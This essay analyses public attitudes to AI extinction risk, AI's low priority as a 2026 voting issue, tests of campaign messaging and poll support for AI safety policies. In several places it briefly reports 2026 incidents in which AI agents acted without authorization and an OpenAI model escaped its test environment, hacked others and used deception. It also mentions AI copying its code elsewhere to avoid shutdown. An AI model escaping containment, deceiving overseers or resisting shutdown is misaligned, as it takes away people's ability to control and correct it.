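Some people dismiss AI catastrophe because nobody has built an AI that could kill everyone, while nuclear weapons already exist and the climate is already warming. They think attention and money should go to the dangers that are already here.

The public ranks other dangers above AI. Nuclear war led the August 2025 poll with 55%, and climate change, a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%) also finished ahead of AI (16%). A month later, in YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), AI got 12%, a drop about as large as chance could produce. Young adults were more likely than people 65 and over to choose both climate change (49% to 26%) and AI (21% to 11%). They can therefore worry more about AI than older people do and still think another danger should come first.

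Such rankings are a poor guide to actual danger. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites an estimate by Toby Ord, one of the nonprofit's advisors, that the chance of an asteroid causing human extinction is about one in a million. In 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. Even if that figure is a thousand times too high, AI is still 50 times as dangerous as asteroids, yet the public ranks asteroids above AI. Rankings also change with the news. YouGov found that the share of Britons who considered nuclear war a likely cause of extinction rose from 43% to 61% after Russia invaded Ukraine, while the shares for other causes barely changed.

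The best reply is that governments can prepare for several disasters at once, and the CAIS statement asked only that AI be one priority among others. Preparation also has to start before a danger becomes urgent, particularly if nobody knows how long it will take.

Some critics argue that talk of extinction does harm because it draws attention away from problems AI is already causing, such as biased decisions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people that found no such effect. This is evidence that ordinary people can worry about both, but survey experiments can't show what happens in a legislature, where time is scarcer.

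It became harder to call the danger remote in the summer of 2026, because AI agents were by then doing things that nobody had authorized. This didn't show that AI is more dangerous than nuclear war, and it is still reasonable to worry more about nuclear war, but that isn't a reason to ignore AI.

### AI lacks intelligence or a will of its own

One person told Rethink Priorities in 2023 that AI was "just taking information and rewriting it". That no longer describes agents that carry out long tasks by themselves well. Even in 2023 it was a weak reason for doing nothing, because it works only if people would notice when AI became dangerous and would then have time to respond. Rethink Priorities noticed that many people concluded there was no need to worry because AI was not dangerous yet, without mentioning either assumption.

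The argument about will is harder to settle. Skeptics argue that humans want to survive and dominate because evolution favored ancestors who did, while engineers design AI and needn't give it such desires. But a system can pursue a goal without feelings, as a chess program does when it takes its opponent's pieces. The disagreement is about whether training can produce systems that pursue goals persistently enough to be dangerous. An agent that takes unauthorized steps to finish a task is some evidence that it can, but such an agent is still far from being able to defeat humanity.

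The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) expects machines to become superintelligent eventually, but says in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that he has never seen a sophisticated account of how they would get from wanting power to killing every human. People are numerous, widely scattered and good at surviving wars.

People who fear extinction can reply that nobody can predict exactly how a much stronger opponent will win. That is true, but it also makes their claim hard to test, and it isn't unreasonable to ask for a plausible route to extinction. None of the incidents of 2026 came close to showing one. Marcus's objection is weaker against a permanent loss of human control, which wouldn't require AI to kill everyone.

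### Machines can be switched off

Several people in the 2023 study thought AI would always depend on humans. One said they did not fully understand AI and asked why nobody could simply shut off the computer running it.

An off switch works if someone notices the problem in time, can reach every copy of the system and is willing to do without it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers catastrophe almost certain, argues that a system able to modify itself could store parts of its code elsewhere (reported in Koçak, Puranam and Truong, *Why They Disagree*, 2026). Willingness may be the first of these conditions to fail. If hospitals, banks and armies relied on a system, shutting it down could itself be a disaster, and its operators would have good reasons to wait for more evidence.

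The idea that AI does only what people tell it to do is wrong, because some agents act without permission. But people may still be able to stop an agent that disobeys, so switching systems off remains a safeguard. This safeguard will become less reliable if AI gets better at hiding what it is doing or if people depend on AI more.

Other people in the study disagreed with the statement because they expected government regulation to keep AI under control, but their optimism depends on governments treating the danger as a priority.

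### The idea is science fiction

Films can make the danger seem silly, but the fact that something happens in a story isn't evidence for or against its happening in reality. Novelists described trips to the moon long before engineers built a rocket that could get there.

A better version of the objection is that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. One person in the 2023 study, who had written a research paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity, pointed out that we were still here 39 years later. Few Americans trust such predictions. When YouGov asked in September 2025 about most people who predict when the world will end, 29% said they were honest but inaccurate, 25% mentally unstable, 24% lying and 1% accurate.

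Past false alarms are a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date. They are weaker evidence about whether extinction is possible, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. People who predicted doom in the past also usually had no machine to examine, whereas researchers can now test AI systems for deception or disobedience. The results of those tests should count for more than films or failed prophecies.

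### Companies are promoting their product

In the fall of 2026, commentators on both the left and the right argued that the AI industry benefits from stories about extinction. On the left, Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that such stories promote AI by suggesting that a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone must also be worth an enormous investment. Serazio (2026) makes a similar argument for business readers in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. On the right, David Marcus (2026), in *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems*, accuses the companies of distracting people from social media addiction and biased algorithms. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed.

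Gary Marcus agrees that warnings of doom have made AI companies richer, but he thinks many insiders believe them. He quotes Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, who wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives tend to tone it down in public. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Their sincerity doesn't make them right, and Marcus doubts that technical experts know much about how the rest of the world works.

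A self-serving warning can still be true. The industry's interests are a good reason to discount what its executives say and to look for evidence they don't control. Hinton and Bengio, for example, have warned of the danger without an AI company's product to sell.

Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, extends the argument to the incidents themselves, saying that stories of rogue agents generate press and impress investors. They may well do so, but this explanation is more plausible for a company's account of its own laboratory than for events that affect others. OpenAI's agents probed Hugging Face, a separate company with its own records and no interest in advertising OpenAI's products. After 2026 the objection still supports independent investigation, but it is weak grounds for assuming that nothing happened.

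None of the themes in the 2023 study covered company hype. Commentators may have popularized the idea since then, but nobody has measured how many people dismiss the danger mainly for this reason.

### People will adapt

The study also had no theme for the argument that people will adapt to the dangers of AI, though experts who play down those dangers often make it. Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero, says that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures. He expects AI to improve gradually and people to have AI assistants that block attacks by other AIs, much as filters block spam.

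People have usually adapted to dangerous technology by learning from accidents. Yampolskiy objects that this works only if someone survives to learn the lesson, which extinction would rule out. Both views could be right about the past, but they differ on whether AI's failures will start small and grow slowly enough for people to fix the causes.

The incidents of 2026 partly support each of them. People survived these failures and could study them, as LeCun's argument requires. But the incidents also happened while the companies were building more capable systems, so they don't show that safety measures are keeping up.

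### Whose disagreements the podcast study measured

*Why They Disagree*, released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, is a study of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview program about science and technology, so it isn't evidence about why members of the public disagree. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the guests' conclusions about AI and the facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values behind them. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones to find where they conflicted.

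The conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs (82%). The researchers separated basic disagreements from those that would disappear if a more basic one were resolved. About 40% of the basic disagreements were about cause and effect, such as whether good AI systems could keep bad ones in check. Another 26% were about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable.

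The method could have missed some conflicts because speakers often leave their values unstated, although it used models to try to infer unstated assumptions. Guests on a technology podcast may also be unusually inclined to argue about mechanisms.

Many members of the public talked about priorities when giving their reasons in 2023. Most of those who explained their priorities compared how severe or how close the dangers were, and they weren't saying that human extinction would be acceptable. If forecasts drive much of the public's disagreement too, new evidence should be able to change people's minds.

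### People who never think of AI

The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies public awareness of existential risks, asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI. In December 2022, only 7% named AI, robots or computers. The share rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the summer of 2026. Each survey had about 300 participants from Prolific, so the latest 10-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, though the Observatory warns that some participants don't take the question seriously.

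People may leave AI off such a list without rejecting the risk, either because they think three other events are likelier or because AI doesn't come to mind. Rethink Priorities found that 9% of 1,452 British adults named AI without prompting in 2024, compared with about 17% who had picked it from YouGov's list a year earlier. By contrast, 58% named climate change unprompted and 38% picked it from the list. If people had left AI out only because they thought other dangers were likelier, showing them a list should not have nearly doubled its share, so either they hadn't thought of it or they were afraid of looking silly.

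Some people dismiss the risk from AI because they dismiss every threat of extinction, so arguments about whether AI could be switched off are irrelevant to them. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 17% of respondents were not even somewhat concerned about any of nine possible causes, from nuclear weapons to alien invasion. They probably made up about a third of those who were unconcerned about AI.

### Psychological explanations

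*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) proposes three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction put people off: they avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unrelated to their own experience. Psychologists have studied each tendency in other settings, but these explanations are hypotheses when applied to AI.

Avoiding thoughts of death can't by itself explain why people dismiss AI in particular. Nuclear war is at least as grim, and a majority of Americans choose it as a likely cause of extinction. Misjudging exponential growth fits the "not yet" answers better. Something that starts at 1% of a dangerous level and doubles every year is only at 16% after four years, but passes 100% before the end of the seventh. People who expect the same gain each year would feel safe for too long. However, some who say "not yet" may have good reasons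 to expect progress to slow. Lack of personal experience could explain why AI ranks below pandemics, but not why it ranks below asteroids, since few people have experienced an asteroid strike either.

People can also use psychology to explain away fear of AI. Those who expect the world to end may see each new technology as the cause, and one in ten Americans in YouGov's 2023 poll were at least somewhat concerned about all nine possible causes of extinction it listed. The German broadcaster DW describes a study that asked Americans from several religious backgrounds how close the end of the world felt and whether humans would cause it, including through AI. But religious expectation doesn't explain the recent rise in concern well. In September 2025, 21% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats told YouGov they expected the end of the world predicted in the Book of Revelation to come in their lifetime,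 but it was liberals who became more afraid of AI.

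## Why worry rarely becomes a political priority

Far more American voters think AI is likely to end humanity than consider it a top political issue. In the mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters that Jain reported, 27% thought extinction was likely, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Most of those who thought extinction was likely, 25% of all respondents, didn't choose AI.

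Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and made AI a priority. Voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to make AI a priority (about 7% did, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else). About two-thirds of the voters who chose AI didn't think extinction was likely, so they probably had jobs, children or data centers in mind.

### AI as a voting issue in 2026

AI also ranked near the bottom in other polls that made people choose between issues. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1% of 1,500 likely voters in battleground districts said AI should be Congress's top priority. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) gave voters a list of 16 issues facing the country. One percent called AI the biggest issue and 3% the second biggest, level with taxes and drug abuse.

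AI did no better when people answered in their own words. Pew asked 2,779 registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. Twenty-nine percent mentioned the economy, and fewer than 4% mentioned AI (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*).

A later AP-NORC poll got a much higher figure by letting people choose as many issues as they liked. In October, it found that 35% of adults considered AI one of the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

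| Dates (2026) | Source | What people chose | AI | Another issue, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 5–14 | Navigator Research | Top priority for Congress | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |
| May 29–June 3 | Jain | Two most important issues | 6% | not given |
| June | Echelon Insights | Biggest and second-biggest issues | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| July 6–12 | Daniller and colleagues | One issue for candidates to discuss, in their own words | under 4% | Economy, 29% |
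| October 8–12 | EconoTimes, from AP-NORC | Every issue that is among the most important | 35% | Economy, 85% |

The 35% doesn't show that AI became more important to voters over the summer, because people in that poll could choose several issues. 84% chose the cost of living, 69% healthcare and 64% the war with Iran. With AI and the economy, the shares add up to 337%, so the average person chose more than three of the five issues. Many people who chose AI would drop it if they could name only two. Only repeating one of the earlier questions could show whether AI has moved up the list.

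Most voters in the November election considered another issue more important than AI. In an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters, about 4 in 10 called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). The remaining 3 in 10 or so were split among all other issues, including immigration and healthcare.

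AI did reach voters through data centers. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In Gallup's October poll, 30% of registered voters called data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran, EconoTimes reports. Data centers were an issue in Ohio's Senate race, and exit polls show that opponents of local construction favored the winner, Democrat Sherrod Brown (CBS News, 2026). But Democrats are more likely than Republicans to oppose data centers, so most of these voters might have chosen Brown anyway. Since most objections to data centers are local, even a vote decided by the issue would be weak evidence of fear of catastrophe.

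### Why people who expect extinction vote on other things

Jain's headline goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". A voter limited to two choices can still care about many issues. Someone who can't afford groceries this month may sensibly put prices first, particularly if they expect extinction to be decades away.

Some of the 27% may also hold the belief only weakly. A person who first considered extinction by AI during the interview has had no time to connect it with their other political views.

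An issue also gives people little reason to choose between candidates who seem equally bad on it. Someone might consider AI the greatest danger in the world but see no difference between the parties on it, and so vote on healthcare, where they see a difference. Much of the electorate sees little to choose between the parties on AI. Ipsos (2026) asked in October which party people trusted to do a better job on 13 issues. On AI, 49% trusted neither, the highest share for any issue, followed by 41% on reducing corruption. Daniller and colleagues found in July that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy, compared with at most 33% on any other issue they listed.

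This may be starting to change. In July, 22% agreed with the Democrats on AI and 23% with the Republicans. By October, 26% trusted the Democrats more and 19% the Republicans, a gap too large to be chance. However, the July question was about agreeing with a party's policies and the October question was about trusting it to do a better job, so some of the shift could come from the change in question.

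Politicians have little reason to offer a clearer choice on AI while they think voters aren't interested. In the April edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Low salience can therefore sustain itself, since voters rank AI low partly because no candidate gives them a choice on it.

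Midterm elections also tend to be about the president. In July, 42% of registered voters described their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump and 22% as a vote for him, according to Daniller and colleagues. Voters who mainly want to stop or support a president have less attention left for any single policy.

Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for people who don't see AI affecting their own lives. He compares it with the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. Polls had shown that ending it would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Further evidence comes from The Argument's poll, in which voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Two industries are limited evidence, though, and people may value those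 jobs for other reasons.

If Jain is right, an AI disaster could make the issue a priority very quickly. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, worried that it might take a crisis. Most people could hear about the incidents of summer 2026 without being affected, so those incidents were not that kind of crisis. Campaigners have been testing whether messaging can make the issue a priority without waiting for one.

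### Messages about jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues, examines which messages about AI would make people likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They tested the messages online on 1,063 Americans in October 2025.

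The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. A message has a positive score if people chose it as the most compelling more often than as the least, and a score of zero if they chose it equally often as each. This method avoids a common problem with rating scales, which let people rate everything as very convincing.

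Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The paper's opening summary says existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was last or second-to-last in most groups and fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. People 65 and over responded most strongly to jobs and children, those aged 25 to 34 to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 to mental health.

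The method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them would persuade anyone to act. One theme must finish last even if all six are persuasive. The researchers also didn't count actual petitions or phone calls. There is reason for caution about the winning theme, because people in the researchers' own focus groups worried about their jobs but rarely connected this with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

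Three messages are also a small sample for a theme. One unusual message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. The existential risk messages might similarly have scored better with different wording.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. These messages are also about catastrophe, because a weapon built with AI could kill millions of people. The results therefore suggest that an unfamiliar cause puts people off more than the size of a disaster does. That fits the finding that more Americans fear people misusing AI than fear AI agents acting on their own.

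### Warnings from executives and a real incident

The research firm Engagious tried to make AI catastrophe more believable. In its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women listened to a script arguing for AI safety rules. They turned a dial up or down as they listened, so moderators could see which passages persuaded them and which put them off.

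The first round, in late July, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script had a "sizable persuasive effect" and worked for both conservatives and liberals.

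This idea is promising but has little evidence behind it so far. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or any scores, and nobody heard the new script without the incident for comparison. Besides the incident, the second script included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. Participants liked the new claim much better. Any of these changes could have helped, as could a different set of participants.

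Polling also suggests the incident may not change many conservative minds outside a focus group. YouGov found conservatives no more worried about extinction in September 2026 than in 2023, although the incident was public by then. Perhaps most conservatives, like most of the participants, hadn't heard of it. Or perhaps a story has more effect in a moderated discussion than in a news feed, where people also hear politicians and commentators dismissing it.

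### Headlines about extinction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran much larger experiments with control groups. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* covers three studies from 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news stories in the same newspaper style, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

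People who read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing them than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small.

Their ratings of present harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss did not consistently fall. In May they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In June, with more participants, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. The June result makes a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Stories about extinction may therefore distract people from present harms, but probably not by much.

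The studies offer less evidence about political priorities. Hoes and Gilardi mainly report what people believed, just after reading the headlines, about what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter. A slightly higher rating may fade within days, and it is a much smaller change than a change in how someone votes.

Participants rated the potential impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, although everyone dying would plainly be worse than biased hiring. This may help explain why worry about AI catastrophe rarely becomes a political priority. Many people may agree that AI threatens humanity's existence without picturing what that means. If so, the belief would have little influence on what they consider most important.

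### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded.

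*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports that the median estimate of 89 attendees rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. This overstates the change, because when the bands are this wide, a few people crossing a boundary near the middle can move the median by 20 points. Sixty-one percent chose the same band both times, 33% moved up and 7% moved down. The mean, calculated from the middle of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

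The audience was also very different from the public. Most people who spend an evening at a talk with that title are already interested in the danger, and many believe in it. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was about ten times that of AI researchers in 2023. Ninety-three percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023. The results can't show how well Soares would persuade people who think the idea is silly, because such people had little reason to come.

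Of the 15 attendees who had previously heard only a little about the argument, the most relevant group, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers may therefore be easier to persuade, but this group was very small and had chosen to attend. The comparison also omits about half of the roughly 180 people present, including 40 who answered only before the talk. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the true change was smaller than measured.

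There was no follow-up, so the effect may not have lasted. Even if it did, The Argument's poll suggests that raising someone's estimate of the risk of extinction does little to make AI a voting priority.

### Whether to lead with nearer harms

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. According to the paper, lobbyists and officials mostly decide what happens when the public ignores an issue, and in the United States they currently favor faster development. Warnings of extinction have had years of publicity without producing a mass movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" have stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. The paper argues that once people are angry about harms they recognize, they will demand rules that also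 reduce the larger risks.

That last step is the weak one, because people may get exactly the rules they ask for. A law against chatbots that befriend children wouldn't make a company check whether its next model resists being shut down, nor would retraining programs or limits on data centers near homes. The Hugging Face incident began in a test environment, so a law about consumer products might not have applied to it. Legislators who have passed a popular law on children and AI may also feel they have dealt with AI, and campaigners would then have to start again with less public anger behind them.

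Some rules would help with both kinds of harm. An agency whose staff can test chatbots for risks to teenagers could also test for dangerous abilities, and a duty to report serious incidents could cover both. But this depends on how the law is written, and campaigners who never mention catastrophe will find it hard to explain why the law should cover it.

Campaigners against nuclear weapons mobilized people over the possible end of the world. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that their case was different because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. That was a good answer in 2025. Since the incidents of 2026, however, people who warn about AI can also point to real events, though far less terrible ones, and such events make a difference if Engagious is right.

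The evidence favors campaigning on both present harms and catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that campaigners can talk about extinction without making people care much less about present harms. The script that worked best for Engagious began with jobs, data centers and children, moved on to the Hugging Face incident, and only then raised catastrophe and asked for specific rules. Participants had supported those rules even when they weren't worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to convince everyone of the danger, as long as they ask for rules that address it.

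Nobody has tested whether emphasizing nearer harms leads people to demand narrower rules. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about harm to children, about extinction, about both or about neither, then ask them to rank AI among other issues and to choose between a law that protects children from chatbots and one that requires safety tests for the most powerful systems. If those who read only about children ranked AI higher but mostly chose the chatbot law, the worry about narrow rules would be justified. The researchers should repeat the questions a month later to check whether any effect lasts long enough to matter in an election.

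## Which safety policies each group supports

Most Americans in both parties want AI regulated more strictly, and several polls put Republican support at about 60%. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, including 74% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 61% of Republicans. Navigator is a progressive pollster, but other pollsters found similar Republican support. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, covered in the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), 80% of Democratic and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter rules. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little.

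"More regulation" could mean anything from labels on fake videos to a ban on new models. The most detailed figures on particular policies come from the June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation. The table lists some of the poll's results, roughly from the mildest policy to the most drastic. Differences of less than about 10 points between the parties could be due to chance.

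| Policy | How voters answered | All | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. | Under 35 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails rather than no regulation | Choice of two | 78% | 82% | 74% | 77% | 75% | 84% |
| Safety tests before release | After arguments for and against | 71% | 72% | 69% | 72% | 46% | 83% |
| Required rather than voluntary government review | Choice of two | 65% | 70% | 62% | 62% | 50% | 74% |
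| Safety standards shared with other countries | After arguments for and against | 55% | 55% | 60% | 49% | 44% | 61% |
| A guaranteed off switch | Agree or disagree | 86% | 88% | 86% | 83% | 74% | 94% |
| State rules, at least until Congress acts | Choice of three | 70% | 73% | 70% | 67% | 62% | 72% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can control it | Agree or disagree | 82% | 84% | 79% | 83% | 76% | 91% |
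| Ban on more powerful AI until proved safe, rather than no regulation | Choice of two | 63% | 73% | 60% | 56% | 64% | 74% |
| The same ban, rather than guardrails | Choice of two | 21% | 26% | 19% | 18% | 24% | 21% |

### Guardrails, tests and independent standards

In September the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 91% of adults thought it was important for the United States to set guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it was very important. Eighty-six percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

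Totals this high limit how much any large group can disagree. If Republicans are 30% of adults, at least 70% of them called guardrails important, even if everyone who didn't was a Republican. For independent standards, the minimum is 53%. Adults under 30 are about a fifth of the population, so their minimums are lower: 55% for guardrails, which is still a majority, and 30% for independent standards.

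"Guardrails" are easy to support because people can imagine whichever rules they like. The AI Policy Institute's poll was more specific, describing required safety and security measures that would, for example, stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control. Only 8% of voters preferred no regulation.

In the same poll, 62% of voters also preferred safety standards led by the government, while 24% preferred standards led by the companies. But Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside both the government and the industry to regulate AI, so the word "independent" may have won Quinnipiac's proposal some of its support.

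Age divides voters more than party does on these policies. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 46% of voters under 35 supported a bill requiring safety tests and 32% opposed it, while 83% of those 65 and over supported it. The institute's young respondents may have been unusual or careless, but a May poll drawn from a national voter file also found older voters keener on regulation, according to Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*. Among those 65 and over, 88% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation and 84% considered regulation urgent, compared with 66% and 69% of voters under 30. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

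The Annenberg Public Policy Center found little difference by age, with 74% of people under 30 and 70% of those 65 and over saying the government had done too little to regulate AI. Young people may be unhappy with the government's inaction without wanting it to decide which models companies can release. Most of them probably support mild rules, but their support for required testing is much less certain.

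### Off switches and penalties

Most Republicans (83%) and Democrats (88%) support an off switch. Similarly, about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll in Fortune said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation.

But people who want an off switch don't necessarily want the government to have emergency shutdown powers. The AI Policy Institute's statement didn't specify who would operate the switch or when. A law that let officials turn off a system used by banks and hospitals would give them a lot of power over private companies, and some voters object even to government testing of AI models. After reading that such testing could give the government too much influence over companies, 59% supported it and 23% opposed it. Support for shutdown powers could well be closer to 59% than to the 86% who wanted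 an off switch.

Penalties for AI companies are also popular. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports on a survey of almost 6,200 registered voters for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has campaigned on AI policy. About 80% of voters nationally wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harming children. Sixty-nine percent supported major fines or penalties if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% supported them if it gave instructions to a terrorist.

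Only 43% of respondents would punish a company for giving a student wrong answers. The survey included extra voters in five Republican states (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) and in Michigan, a swing state. Support for penalties in these six states was usually a little above the national figure.

### State laws and preemption

Under preemption, a national law stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. Republican leaders in Congress have twice failed to attach it to must-pass bills. Toscano and Stone found that 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate how businesses and households use AI. The Institute for Family Studies opposes preemption, but the AI Policy Institute also found little support for simply barring states from regulating AI. Only 16% of voters and 20% of Republicans chose that option.

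But half of voters in the institute's poll wanted states to regulate AI *until Congress passes federal legislation*. Together with the 16%, that makes about two-thirds who would apparently accept an end to state rules once a federal law existed, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In the spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulation, 15% wanted the states to, and the other third weren't sure. Support for the states was 15% in each party.

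Preemption is therefore unpopular when nothing would replace state law, but it could win majority support as part of a federal safety law. That support would depend on the federal law's strength, because people who want states to act until Congress does might not accept a weak one.

Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment to see whether politicians could lose votes by supporting preemption. They told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate who supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. They chose the party and policy at random. Respondents then said whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

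Republicans' answers varied greatly by state. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, voters aligned with either party reacted badly to Republican candidates who supported preemption. In the states where he did worst, Republican-aligned voters were more likely to support such candidates. Supporting preemption did not reduce Republican candidates' overall support there or in swing states. Perhaps Republicans in Democratic states expect their state governments to pass rules they dislike and want Congress to prevent that.

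These answers probably exaggerate the effect on elections. Each respondent had just read about a single policy, while voters in an election also hear about prices, healthcare and the candidates. Few voters make AI a priority. Toscano and Stone also advise caution about what people say would change their vote.

### Slowing down, stopping and banning

Most Americans support slowing AI development. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% of respondents chose slowing down. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, so 77% wanted development to slow or stop. That month, CBS News also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) describes a September Reuters/Ipsos poll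 in which more than half of respondents thought a slowdown would be good.

Support for slowing AI development predates the summer's warnings. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a March Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that development needed to slow down. Republicans are less sure than Democrats. Only about half of Republicans told AP-NORC in September that AI was developing too fast, so any Republican majority for a slowdown is probably narrow.

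Support for a halt is harder to measure because it depends heavily on the alternatives offered. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, where people rated each approach separately, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The survey was for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In Politico's poll, 48% favored a pause over continuing to build powerful AI for its benefits, according to Landymore. In Quinnipiac's poll, where people could choose a slowdown instead, only 30% wanted to stop.

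Politico's results also differed by 2024 vote. People who voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, preferred a pause to continued development by 58% to 28%. Trump voters were almost evenly split, at 44% to 40%.

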